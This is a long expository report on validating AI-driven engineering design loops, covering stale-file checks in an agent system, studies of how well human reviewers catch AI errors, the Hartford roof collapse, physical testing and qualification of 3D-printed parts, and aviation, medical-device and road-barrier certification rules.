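A change to the propellant mixture shows why the links matter. At the selected ratio of 1.09 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of fuel, oxygen makes up 52% of the flow. Raising the ratio to 1.65 would increase that share to 62%, and engineers would have to recalculate the injectors, the cooling, the temperatures and any stress that depends on them.

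Just before a solver starts, a separate check compares the submitted files with the register and blocks any that a newer version has replaced, even if the old file is undamaged. Consequential decisions stay with engineers, who approve the requirements, important changes to models or safety limits, expensive simulations and the final selection. Rejecting a proposal leaves the accepted design unchanged, and a record of the proposal stays in the log for engineers to examine.

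He and colleagues tested these checks in three controlled scenarios, each run once with the checks on and once with them off.

| Scenario | Checks on | Checks off |
|---|---|---|
| New propellant mixture | 24 items in 11 stages marked stale, and 7 stages added to the list of work to repeat | No newly stale items found |
| New material data for the strength calculation only | 5 items in 4 stages marked stale | No newly stale items found |
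| Outdated geometry file sent to the strength solver | Blocked | Accepted |

The material change is a useful test of whether the software marks too many items as stale. Marking everything stale would be safe but would waste days of computing. The software marked only the items that the researchers had listed beforehand.

Six short runs can show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how reliable it would be in a company. All six stopped before any solver started. The researchers had also built the system and recorded its dependencies themselves. If nobody records that a seal depends on the wall temperature, the system won't mark the seal's results as stale when that temperature changes. The baseline was RocketAgent with its own checks turned off, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over engineers using ordinary version control. The scenarios also didn't test whether engineers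 approve the right changes.

Files can also be up to date but mismatched. During the main design run, a strength calculation returned a pass even though the agent had paired a temperature profile with the wrong cooling design. The agent noticed and repeated the calculation. An agent could miss such an error, so a reviewer should trace at least one important result back to its inputs.

### How often reviewers catch errors

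Some of the closest experiments to this kind of review used engineering students. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets, 30 times each. Nearly all were students, and only five were working professionals. They could rotate each bracket and see its mass and simulated displacement under load. They also saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI model, that was right in 71% of the cases that had a right answer.

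When mass and displacement were the only objectives, the median student rejected 83% of the wrong suggestions but followed only 73% of the right ones, so the students relied on the AI too little rather than too much. When the researchers added manufacturing time as a third objective, the median student rejected 67% of the wrong suggestions, while the median in a group that also saw an example explaining each suggestion was 83%. Each student saw only six wrong suggestions, so these two medians differ by one answer, and the study found no evidence that the explanation helped.

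Advice had more influence when the two brackets were equally good. With two objectives, the median participant followed an arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time, but with three objectives the figure was close to chance. These participants had accurate data on both brackets. Reviewing a finalist design is harder because the reported stress may be wrong.

*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) comes closer to that problem. In two exams, 24 students looked for errors in AI-written solutions and also solved ordinary problems. They averaged 21.2 marks out of 25 for the critiques and 19.1 for the ordinary problems, and the critique scores were higher on seven of the eight topics. On the eighth, stress concentration, the AI's solution had a fundamental flaw rather than a few mistakes, and students averaged 18 for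 the critique against 21.3 for the ordinary problem. That comparison rests on one question with 12 students on each side, and the two kinds of question had different marking schemes. Still, it suggests that people find slips in a sound analysis more easily than they notice that the whole approach is wrong.

Students may not know when they are missing something. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) reports that 84.2% of students at the end of a Boston University mechanics course felt able to judge whether an AI's solution was correct.

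Visible faults are easier to find than hidden ones. In the InstructMesh study, 12 people with no CAD experience found 90.4% of the flaws in AI-made models, such as missing openings and stray lumps. They knew to look for flaws, and the test included only visible ones. The researchers note that people may not notice a wall that is too thin inside until someone prepares the print, or until after it fails.

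Evidence on experienced professionals comes from other fields. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. When the fair mark was 8 and the label named a colleague, the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points away from it on average, nearly half the original three-point error. The AI label made this gap an estimated 22% larger. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference.

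Practising engineers may do better than these results suggest. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI used lay people or crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of overreliance, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. But none of the experiments described here gave experienced engineers a faulty simulation with a passing score, so they can't show how often a reviewer would stop a design that had wrongly passed the checks in a design loop.

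### The Hartford arena roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum in Connecticut was a 91 by 110 metre space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. Its designers departed from normal practice in several ways to save money, and used an advanced computer analysis to confirm that the roof was safe. It collapsed under heavy snow early on 18 January 1978, hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game, and nobody was hurt.

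Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, describe a series of warnings. While the roof frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported that some joints had moved too far, and nobody acted. After jacks lifted the frame into place, its measured deflection was twice what the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that they expected such differences. A subcontractor then found that the outside panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay. In 1974 a member of the public asked about the sagging roof, and the engineers and contractor assured the city that it was fine.

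A short calculation would have shown that the deflection needed an explanation. The frame weighed 28% more than the engineers had estimated (23 pounds per square foot instead of 18). Deflection rises in proportion to load, so the extra weight could explain a 28% increase in deflection, but not the 100% increase. The remaining difference implies that the frame was more than a third less stiff than the model. By comparison, the EASA draft gives 5% as a commonly accepted difference for deformations.

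Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city, found that the computer model included only the main bars and applied the roof load only at the main joints, so it could not show how poorly the other bars braced the long ones at the top. The outer top bars had effective bracing every 9.14 metres instead of the specified 4.57. Doubling the unbraced length reduced the load at which these slender bars would buckle to about a quarter of what it would have been with the specified bracing. The roof fell at roughly half the load it should have carried.

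Other investigators disagreed about the cause. One firm agreed there were gross design errors but thought the bars had failed by twisting. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld, and the roof's engineers disputed the city's report. Whichever explanation is right, the frame deflected twice as far as the model predicted, so the engineers had no good reason to keep trusting the analysis.

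The project also lacked an independent reviewer. Hartford's licensing department did not require the outside peer review it usually required for projects of this size, and Lev Zetlin Associates thought a second opinion would probably have found the faults. The construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to oversee the work, calling it a waste of money, and did the inspections himself. As a result, the designers judged the warnings about their own work. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) describes the engineers' "obvious faith in their design and the computer analysis".

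The collapse shows how reasonable it can seem at the time to dismiss each warning, although one case can't show how often people do so because they trust the software.

### When approval becomes a formality

Reviewers may still end up approving whatever they receive. If one finalist in 50 is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time. At four reviews a day, that reviewer will receive a faulty design about once every two and a half working weeks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. A finalist with an excellent score and a full list of passed checks could easily have the same effect.

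The objection largely holds for approvals that people give dozens of times a day, which is a good reason to have only a few review points. Teams can do several things to keep reviews at those points from becoming a formality.

The most direct method is for reviewers to do a hand calculation before they see the loop's result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on faulty AI advice when they had to decide first. For the EXCITE bracket, the reviewer would write down a plausible range for the support forces and the deflection before opening the report. A hand calculation won't reveal a 10% error in a complicated shape or a requirement that nobody wrote down.

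In Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89% of the engineers surveyed said they verify every AI result, but only 52% said they use back-of-the-envelope calculations. The answers are self-reported and the survey was run by a company that makes calculators, so neither figure measures how carefully engineers check.

Seeded errors directly measure how often reviewers catch faults. Someone outside the review team occasionally adds a design with a known fault, such as a missing load case or material data for the wrong alloy, and records whether the reviewers find it. If they find 16 of 20 in a year, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 58% to 92%. If one in 50 real finalists is faulty and the reviewers do equally well on real faults, about one in 250 finalists would be faulty and still pass. The 20 extra reviews would take 40 hours.

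Seeding also reminds reviewers that faults exist. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about AI mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. These figures are self-reports rather than counts of errors caught, and a warning is weaker than regular practice. The seeded faults also need to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, such as floating panels and missing bolt faces, the detection rate will not show how well reviewers catch subtle mistakes in the set-up. The version register must mark each seeded design so that nobody can release it by accident, but reviewers must not be able to see the mark.

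Finally, reviewers need the right to stop the work, and it should be easy to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many companies' procedures create the same problem by requiring only a signature to approve a design but a report and a meeting to refuse it. A better rule lets one reviewer stop a design with a short written reason, which the design team must then answer. If nobody completes a review by the deadline, the design should stay unapproved.

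Stopping early also loses little time in a fast loop, since a team could repeat the whole stent search in a day and a half. At Hartford, the frame was in place 25 metres above the floor before anyone could compare its deflection with the prediction, and admitting a mistake by then would have been very expensive.

The team can then check whether its reviews are working. If reviewers miss most of the seeded errors, spend five minutes on a review that should take two hours, or never reject a design even though later tests find faults, the company should not count their approval as evidence that a design is safe.

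## Physical tests before release to manufacture

A manufactured part can differ from the drawings, calculations and data sheets that reviewers use. On 18 March 2025 a home-built Cozy Mk IV aeroplane lost engine power while approaching Gloucestershire Airport and landed short of the runway. The UK's air accident investigators reported that a plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened and collapsed (AAIB, 2025). AVBrief's *3D-Printed Part Failure Causes Cozy Mk IV Crash* reports that the owner who installed the 3D-printed elbow believed its plastic would start to soften at 105 °C. Investigators measured softening temperatures of 52.8 and 54.0 °C in two samples. AVweb's *3D-Printed Part Leads to Homebuilt Accident* reports that the printed elbow also lacked the inner aluminium tube specified in the aircraft's plans.

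The elbow could have passed a simulation that used the 105 °C figure. It would probably also have passed a strength test at room temperature, but heating one small sample would have revealed the problem.

Tests can reveal wrong material data, failure modes that nobody modelled, variation between batches, manufacturing defects and assembly errors. For example, a cooling channel that is open in the CAD model can be clogged in the manufactured part. 3D Printing Industry's *NASA Turns Rocket Alloys into Flight-Ready Hardware Through Iterative Post-Processing* (2026) warns that finding clogged channels in a nozzle during a test firing can delay a rocket programme by months.

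### From material samples to the first production part

The table lists physical tests in order, from small samples to the finished product. The sequence is adapted from *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), published by the US aerospace trade association AIA. AM stands for additive manufacturing, or 3D printing.

| Stage | What engineers test | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
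| Coupons | Simple samples of the material | Strength, fatigue life and how much they vary |
| Features | Samples with a thin wall, a hole or a rough surface | How much weaker the material is in the part's actual details |
| Component | The whole bracket, loaded until it breaks | Whether it fails where and when the simulation predicts |
| Full product | The bracket bolted to the telescope | Joints, fit, vibration and effects on neighbouring parts |
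| First production article | A bracket made by the final process, then cut up | Whether the factory can make what the engineers approved |

Coupon results feed into every later calculation. For printed parts whose failure would matter, NASA's *Guidance on Strength, Fatigue, and Fracture Control Requirements* (2024) uses a design strength that 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. Suppose ten coupons have an average yield strength of 250 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10. If strength follows a bell curve, the standard statistical tables give a multiplier of 3.98 for ten samples, so the design strength is

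250 − 3.98 × 10 ≈ 210 megapascals

With 100 coupons and the same spread, the multiplier falls to 2.68 and the design strength rises to 223 megapascals. A bracket with a peak stress of 196.7 megapascals has a safety factor of 1.27 based on the average strength, but only 1.07 based on the design strength from ten coupons.

Testing more coupons helps only if they represent the variation in production. A hundred coupons from one build can't show how the next lot of powder will behave. NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) therefore requires fully established design values for the tensile strength and fatigue of metals to cover at least five powder lots and ten build or heat-treatment lots.

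Feature tests are especially important for generated shapes, which often have thin ribs. A pore 0.2 mm across takes up 2% of the thickness of a 10 mm block but 20% of the thickness of a 1 mm rib. Tests on thick coupons may therefore overstate the rib's strength.

Engineers learn the most from a component test when they load the part until it breaks. If Goddard had stopped its strength tests on the EXCITE brackets at the required load, every bracket would have passed, and nobody would have learned how inaccurate the strength predictions were. The location of the break also matters, because if a part breaks at the predicted load but in an unexpected place, two errors may have cancelled out.

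Some problems appear only in the full product. AIA's list includes poor sealing, wear, and powder grains that come loose from a printed surface during use. On a telescope, such grains could land on a mirror, and a strength test of the bracket alone would not reveal that risk.

### Qualifying the printer as well as the shape

A machine shop can test a block of metal before milling a bracket from it. A 3D printer forms the metal as it builds the part, so the same design file can produce a sound part on one machine and a weak part on another. In its standard for 3D printing equipment, NASA (2026) compares qualifying each machine's process to the routine qualification of welding.

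Under NASA's 2021 standard for crewed spaceflight, a process is qualified for one specific printer, identified by serial number. The qualified process fixes the powder specification, the printer settings and later steps such as heat treatment. A second, identical printer still needs some tests, though fewer. Because the settings must follow a fixed plan throughout the build, the standard's ordinary route excludes printers that adjust themselves using sensor readings. A team that wanted to extend its design loop into the printer would have to establish the material quality separately for each part.

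After qualifying the process, the factory prints a preproduction article. The build must contain every part, support and test sample planned for production, in the same positions. Engineers then cut the article open, measure its internal dimensions and test metal from the places most likely to be faulty. If the article passes a readiness review, the whole build is frozen, and adding another part in a spare corner of the build plate requires written approval. Each build file has a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

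Most material and machine qualification work can be reused across designs. A team can qualify one alloy on one printer, then use the measured design strengths in the loop to search through any number of bracket designs. Only the chosen designs need their own preproduction articles and component tests. If the team picks the printer after the search, the chosen design may rely on a material strength that the printer can't achieve.

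Tests on a few prototypes will usually miss a rare defect. If one part in 200 has a serious flaw, there is a 95% chance that ten prototypes will all be sound. NASA therefore normally requires a proof test on every printed part except those whose failure would have negligible consequences. Without other guidance, the test load is 1.2 times the highest load expected in service. For the EXCITE bracket's parachute load, that would be about 160 newtons. If the metal is weaker at its working temperature than in the laboratory, the test load has to rise in proportion.

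### A scaffold that nobody tests at full height

Some products are too large to test whole. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) describes how the Swedish institute RISE has assessed prefabricated scaffolding for more than two decades. The result is a load class, which specifies how much the scaffold can safely carry.

1. RISE tests the connections for stiffness, strength and looseness, and tests samples of metal cut from real components.
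2. Engineers build a finite-element model of a section 8 m high and 9 m wide, including measured imperfections such as leaning uprights.
3. The laboratory loads a real section of that size until it fails, usually because it buckles or a component breaks.
4. The engineers accept the model if its failure load and deformations are within 10% of the measurements.
5. They extend the model to a scaffold 24 m high and 15 m wide, switch to the material values and loads in the standard, and calculate the greatest load it can carry.

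The larger scaffold's face has five times the area of the tested scaffold's, and nobody loads a scaffold of that size to check the calculation. NASA also prefers errors below 10% when it compares predictions with pressure tests of printed parts, but it tests the same parts it makes predictions for.

The extension to 24 m assumes that no new kind of failure appears with height, and that errors which were small at 8 m stay small. Both assumptions are uncertain because the lowest uprights carry three times the height of scaffold. If each upright is made of 2 m lengths, it has three joints in the 8 m section and eleven in the 24 m scaffold. In a screening of 38 inputs to the scaffold model, the two that affected the result most were the bending strength of these joints and the looseness where uprights meet horizontal bars. If the model has the joints slightly too stiff and the looseness slightly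 too large, the errors might cancel out at 8 m but not at 24 m.

The effect of lean also grows with height. An upright that leans by 5 mm per metre is 40 mm out of line at 8 m and 120 mm out at 24 m. RISE can measure the lean of the section in its laboratory, but has to assume a value for the full scaffold, which it does not build. The final model also differs from the one that passed the test because it switches to material values from a standard, although these are often lower than the real strength and therefore cautious.

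The rules do not require a mesh check, and the 10% criterion ignores measurement uncertainty. Safety factors are meant to cover such gaps, but Santandrea and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how much margin they leave. The laboratory could test the extension method by validating a model on a 4 m section, extending it to 8 m and predicting the 8 m section's failure load before testing it. This would only double the height instead of tripling it, but a poor prediction would be a clear warning about the method.

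### Choosing which variants to test

A loop can produce dozens of acceptable variants, and testing them all would take away much of its speed. Tests are most useful on the designs closest to a limit, where a small error matters most, and on those least like anything tested before. Suppose a team has five new bracket designs, can test only two, and has already tested ribs up to 13.3 times as long as they are thick.

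| Bracket | Smallest predicted margin | Rib length ÷ thickness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 12 | Test, because it is closest to a limit |
| B | 28% | 24 | Test, because it is least like earlier brackets |
| C | 8% | 12.5 | Rely on A |
| D | 30% | 11 | Rely on A |
| E | 12% | 18 | Wait for B |

If design A breaks where the simulation predicted and at about the predicted load, the result also supports the predictions for C and D, provided they are expected to fail in the same way. If B's ribs buckle when the simulation predicted they would yield, the simulation has missed a failure mode and E needs its own test. B would be easy to leave out of testing because its predicted margin is large.

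The team should test several copies of A. If identical brackets vary in strength with a standard deviation of 4%, about 23% of them will fall below the limit even if the predicted 3% margin is right on average, and testing a single copy would probably not reveal this.

AIA describes a similar approach for printed parts, in which a family of parts shares one set of material data. The parts must have the same powder, printing process and later treatments, and the company must show that their shapes are similar enough. AIA warns that a few tests may not reveal a real difference between two shapes.

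### Changes that need a new test

Teams should agree which changes require a retest before the first test, because afterwards they can easily find a reason to call a change minor and skip the retest. NASA's rules for its more important 3D-printed parts are a useful starting point.

| Change | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| New part shape or new supports | Get the revised production plan approved and normally make a new preproduction article |
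| Different arrangement of the build | Get the revised plan approved, and make a new article if the change could affect the process |
| Another printer of the same kind | Qualify its process and examine an article from it |
| Process requalified and still meeting its original criteria | No new article |

By these rules, thinning one rib counts as a new shape. A loop that keeps improving a design after the preproduction article can therefore create weeks of extra work to save a few grams. It is better to freeze the design, collect possible improvements and put them into one later version.

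These rules mainly protect the manufacturing process, so the team also needs a rule for repeating strength tests. It could require a new test whenever the predicted point of failure moves, the smallest margin falls below an agreed value or the design leaves the tested range.

Makers of road crash barriers in Europe already work with a rule of this kind. A new barrier needs physical crash tests, but simulation alone may be enough for a later variant, such as one with a noise screen added. The change must not significantly affect the properties that govern how the barrier responds to a crash, such as its stiffness. An independent assessor judges whether a change meets this condition.

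### The argument over replacing tests

Supporters of simulation argue that it can cover conditions no laboratory can reproduce. Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE* reports a 2018 talk by Patrick Safarian, a fatigue specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration, who said engineers can learn "a lot more from a good validated analysis" than from a test. He gave the example of a Boeing composite fuselage that had to protect passengers in an impact at 30 feet per second. The test building was too low to reach that speed, so Boeing ran a drop test at 22 feet per second and showed that the simulation matched the result.

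Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the required impact has (30/22)², or 1.86 times, the energy of the tested one. The simulation had to predict how the structure would absorb the extra energy, possibly by crushing parts that had survived the test. Boeing's case was still stronger than one based on simulation alone, and Safarian himself said that testing will always be needed.

Physical tests are limited because laboratories test only a few specimens, under a few conditions, with imperfect instruments. Certification tests for wind turbine blades, for example, cover slow and repeated loads but not hail or bird strikes. Simulation could cover these strikes, but engineers would first need to measure how the blade materials behave under sudden impact, and for most materials that knowledge is still limited.

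Critics worry most about failures that nobody thought to simulate. NASA does not accept analysis alone for its more critical printed parts, partly because of "the potential for unanticipated failure modes". A physical test can reveal such a failure by accident, but only if the test conditions trigger it.

The other criticism is that firms supplying simulations as evidence face fewer checks than accredited test laboratories, which must control their measurement errors and undergo regular outside inspections. Santandrea and colleagues found no equivalent general requirement for these firms, although about 13% of the calculations in RISE's fire study gave less conservative results than the physical tests. NAFEMS publishes a quality standard the firms could follow, but Santandrea and colleagues know of no certification scheme that makes it compulsory. RISE's laboratory accreditation does cover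 its own scaffold simulations, which suggests that the same kind of inspection could work for simulation firms. Accreditation would catch poor records and untrained staff, but a well-run firm could still leave out a failure mode that nobody knows about.

Fewer tests are easiest to justify when a new design closely resembles tested ones. In the EASA talk *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, Herman and Doeland suggest starting the discussion with similar new structures whose analysis method is already approved. Many designs from a loop would qualify, but a shape chosen because it is unlike earlier ones would not.

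Where NASA allows analysis alone, it asks for a larger safety margin. For printed metal structures outside its most critical class, NASA recommends a factor of 1.25 against yielding if the flight part is strength-tested and 1.6 if it is only analysed. The corresponding factors against breaking are 1.4 and 2.0. A simple bar in tension would need 28% more metal to meet the higher yield factor, or 43% more if breaking sets the limit. For a part whose mass depends on strength, a test may well cost less than carrying the extra metal. The EXCITE bracket's mass depends mainly on stiffness, so it might meet the higher factors without any extra metal.

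## Outside approval and legal responsibility

A company can approve some products for release itself, but others need approval from an outside body before they can be sold or flown. That body judges the product and the evidence for it, and usually has no separate rules for shapes proposed by software.

Suppose a design loop makes a load-carrying metal strip a fifth thinner to save weight. Bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of thickness and bending strength to the square, so the strip keeps 0.8³, or about 51%, of its stiffness and 0.8², or 64%, of its strength. The loop could make this change to an aircraft bracket, a bone plate, a road barrier's post or a machine part.

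| Product | Who approves the design | Can simulation replace a test? | Does the thinner version need fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket in a large aeroplane (EU) | EASA or an approved design organisation | Yes, where earlier tests support the analysis | Yes, and the effect of the change decides who gives it |
| Bone plate (US) | FDA, the US medical device regulator | Sometimes, with evidence that the model is credible | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
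| Road barrier (EU) | An independent notified body | Yes, for some variants of a crash-tested barrier | Yes, the certificate has to cover each variant |
| Most machines (EU) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer decides and must justify it | No, but the manufacturer must reassess the machine |

### A bracket on a large aeroplane

A type certificate is the authority's approval of an aircraft's design. Garcia, an EASA structures expert, says in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* that a large aeroplane usually takes five years from application to certificate. Each technical discipline may need 20 to 25 meetings of several days. The manufacturer may produce about 1,500 certification documents, of which EASA may review 40% to 70%. EASA relies on the manufacturer's own checks for the other 450 to 900.

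Later changes to the design are either minor or major. Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Thinning a bracket that holds a cabin shelf might be a minor change, but halving the stiffness of a bracket in the main structure would almost certainly be a major one.

EASA's guidance also classifies a change as major if the company uses methods not previously accepted for that kind of change to show compliance. Replacing a familiar strength test with a new kind of simulation could therefore turn a minor change into a major one. A new material or manufacturing process for a main structural part has the same effect, so 3D printing a frame that the factory used to mill would normally be a major change.

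An approved design organisation is a company whose staff and procedures EASA has examined. It can classify design changes and approve the minor ones itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended this right to certain major changes. Britain has a similar system, set out in the CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges*. A design organisation could therefore approve many small bracket changes a year without the authority reviewing each one first.

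For major changes that go to EASA, the applicant proposes how closely EASA should check each part of the work. The proposal depends on how likely an unnoticed failure to comply is, and how serious it would be. Novelty raises the likelihood. For structures, the examples in EASA (2024) of what may count as novel include additive manufacturing and layouts outside the applicant's experience. For hydraulic systems and landing gear, they include using more simulation than in earlier projects. EASA may therefore check an unusual printed bracket more closely, even though the rules don't mention AI. EASA can also review any compliance data, whatever level of involvement it chose.

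Analysis supported by tests is the accepted evidence for many structural requirements. Garcia describes this for flutter, an airflow-driven vibration that can destroy a wing or tail. The analysis combines models of structure and airflow, and the tests include shaking the aircraft on the ground and flying it. Even painting a control surface typically requires a new flutter assessment, because paint adds mass. A local change can affect vibration in a distant part of the structure, so an engineer can't clear a lighter tail bracket by examining the bracket alone.

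Garcia lists AI surrogates under future developments. A company can use one to search bracket designs today, but should expect to support the design it chooses with conventional analysis and tests.

### Aircraft seats and certification by analysis

Aircraft seats are one of the clearest cases of simulation already replacing tests. The US rule, quoted in the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), requires each seat type to pass dynamic tests or be supported by "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat". The dynamic tests reproduce the forces of an emergency landing on a seat with a dummy in it.

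The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018; current revision November 2024) explains how to use that alternative. The manufacturer first tests a baseline seat, usually the most critical of a family, and validates a computer model against the results. It can then use the model to show that a changed seat complies, even if the change affects the shape or material of the main structure.

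A seat leg that is a fifth thinner could therefore gain approval without a new crash test. However, the manufacturer has to run a new series of dynamic tests if there is a significant change in the material of the fittings that hold the seat to the floor, or in the way they transfer load. Simply moving the fittings usually needs only a static analysis.

The FAA also wants conservative material data when no test supports the result. For parts in the load path, the model must use a design strength set the same way NASA sets it for printed parts. Validation runs may use typical strengths because the aim is to match a real seat.

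In the FAA's worked example, the simulated path of a dummy's head striking a padded wall differed in shape from the measured path by 5.1% horizontally and 8.5% vertically. The simulation also underestimated the head's furthest forward movement by about 8 mm. The FAA expects applicants to explain such differences with data. The software's developer had supplied no formal statement of code verification, so the user vouched for the program instead.

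Certification by analysis is less settled elsewhere in aviation. SAE International wrote its 2025 recommended practice mainly for advanced air mobility, such as electric air taxis, though applicants may use it for other aircraft. It excludes structural design, so it does not cover the design of a bracket. EASA's memorandum on structural simulation is still a draft.

In June 2026, Markus Fischer of the German aerospace centre DLR still described wider use of certification by analysis as a future gain. Aviation Daily's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) reports that DLR tried the method on Airbus A320 flaps, with certification authorities on the team, and that the virtual results agreed with existing tests. Fischer warned that "at the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust". A company can therefore expect to save on later members of a product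 family, but may spend more than usual on the first.

### A bone plate and a stent

A bone plate usually reaches the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* explains that a changed device needs a new notification if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Halving a plate's stiffness could probably have such an effect, because the plate holds a broken bone together. If the manufacturer concludes that a change doesn't need a new notification, it records the decision in its quality system and the FDA doesn't review the change before sale.

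Small changes can add up. In 1997 guidance, since replaced, the FDA told manufacturers to compare each new version with the last version it had cleared and to consider all the changes together. The design loop should therefore keep the cleared design as a fixed reference.

Simulation is an established source of evidence for implants. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models based on physics, and FDA staff described its nine steps in a webinar in January 2024. For the thinner plate, they would work like this:

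1. State a precise question about the device, such as whether the plate resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. "Is the plate safe?" is too broad.
2. Describe what the model calculates and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Rate the risk, from how much the answer depends on the model and how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence that will support the model, such as laboratory tests.
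5. Decide how rigorous each kind must be, for example one test plate or a statistically meaningful number.
6. Explain why the plan should be enough, and ask the FDA for its opinion if useful.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results support using the model for this question.
9. Write a separate report on the model's credibility.

The FDA sets no general threshold for evidence, so its reviewers decide case by case how much is enough. The guidance doesn't cover standalone machine learning models. If a submission combines a physics-based model with machine learning, the FDA recommends separating the two as far as possible and assessing only the physics-based part under these steps. A company that used a neural surrogate to search for designs can avoid much of this difficulty by submitting a full simulation of the final plate. It should run that simulation anyway to recheck the surrogate's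 results.

Stents for arteries usually belong to class III, the FDA's highest risk class, and need premarket approval, which is more demanding than a 510(k). At the webinar, an FDA reviewer said simulation alone could in theory support a class III device if clinical testing was impractical, but called this "a hard road to travel" and suggested combining simulated and clinical data. The magnesium stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned is far from having enough evidence for either approach, since no one has simulated its fatigue life or tested it physically.

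The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, to review most implants. The regulation accepts modelling research that the manufacturer has already shown to be valid, but it normally also requires a clinical investigation for implants and class III devices. A manufacturer can avoid a new investigation for a modified version of its own device if the notified body agrees that the two versions are equivalent and that the existing clinical data are sufficient. Some familiar implants, such as plates and screws, have lighter rules, but a redesigned stent would have to meet the equivalence test, which its thinner or longer struts could make difficult.

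### A road barrier and a packaging machine

If a design loop thins the posts of a crash-tested road barrier by a fifth, the assessor at the notified body has to decide whether simulation alone is enough evidence for the new variant. If the thinning halves the posts' stiffness, the change would be hard to defend as small.

When assessors do accept simulation, a European standard sets numerical limits on the model's error, which Santandrea and colleagues list. If *D* is how far the barrier moves in a crash, in metres, the simulated and measured values may differ by at most

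0.1 + 0.1 × *D* (measured)

If a barrier moved 1 metre in the test, its simulated movement must therefore be between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. The simulation must also reproduce the main events of the crash, such as whether the vehicle rolled over, and the total energy in the calculation must stay within 10% of its starting value.

This tolerance is wide for a design loop that works close to a limit. Suppose a barrier has 1 metre of free space behind it and the loop finds a variant that moves 0.95 metres in simulation. With the largest error that the standard allows, the real barrier could move 1.17 metres and hit whatever stands beyond that space. Santandrea and colleagues criticise the criterion for ignoring uncertainty in both the test and the simulation. A team could allow for the full error by limiting the simulated movement to 0.8 metres.

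An outside assessor would probably never examine the same thin strip if it were inside a packaging machine. For most machines sold in the EU, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file with the calculations and test results, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The law requires outside assessment only for certain listed types. For other types, a manufacturer that relies on simulation doesn't need anyone outside the company to approve that choice before the machine goes on sale.

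### What the certifier sees

Even when an outside body must approve a design, its reviewers seldom run the simulation. According to Santandrea and colleagues, certification bodies normally receive written reports without the models that produced the results, and these reports vary in detail between manufacturers. Certification bodies also can't maintain expertise in every kind of simulation and software tool.

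Road barrier manufacturers won't disclose some details of their simulation models, so the notified body has no direct way to confirm that the reported results came from the model in the report, or that nobody altered them to show compliance. Researchers have proposed software that would manage the models and protect the link between each model and its results. RISE, which certifies barriers, adds its own checks on the mesh, the modelling choices and the consequences of a wrong approval. Santandrea and colleagues expect some manufacturers to resist checks beyond those in the standard, and say that decisions still rely heavily on the individual reviewer.

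A written report can also be accurate but omit the design search. A report on the best of 1,000 designs could describe the right loads and a careful mesh study, yet readers couldn't tell that selection bias had inflated the design's score. The FAA's list of contents for a seat report includes the processor type and operating system but not the number of designs compared. A certifier could already ask for that number, because the FAA and the applicant can agree on additional data.

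Three additions would help a certifier judge a design from a loop: the number of candidates the search scored and how widely the scores varied, the result of a check not used in the search, and an input file for the final design that an independent analyst could run under a confidentiality agreement. The analyst could also check the file for loads in the wrong units or a missing support, which can easily be missed in a summary.

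### Who signs

Approval of a building depends more on the engineer's signature than on product certificates. Designers usually show by calculation that a beam or connection meets the building code, and no one tests the finished building to failure. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer generally has to sign and seal such designs. State laws require that engineer to be in "responsible charge", which means directly controlling and personally supervising the work.

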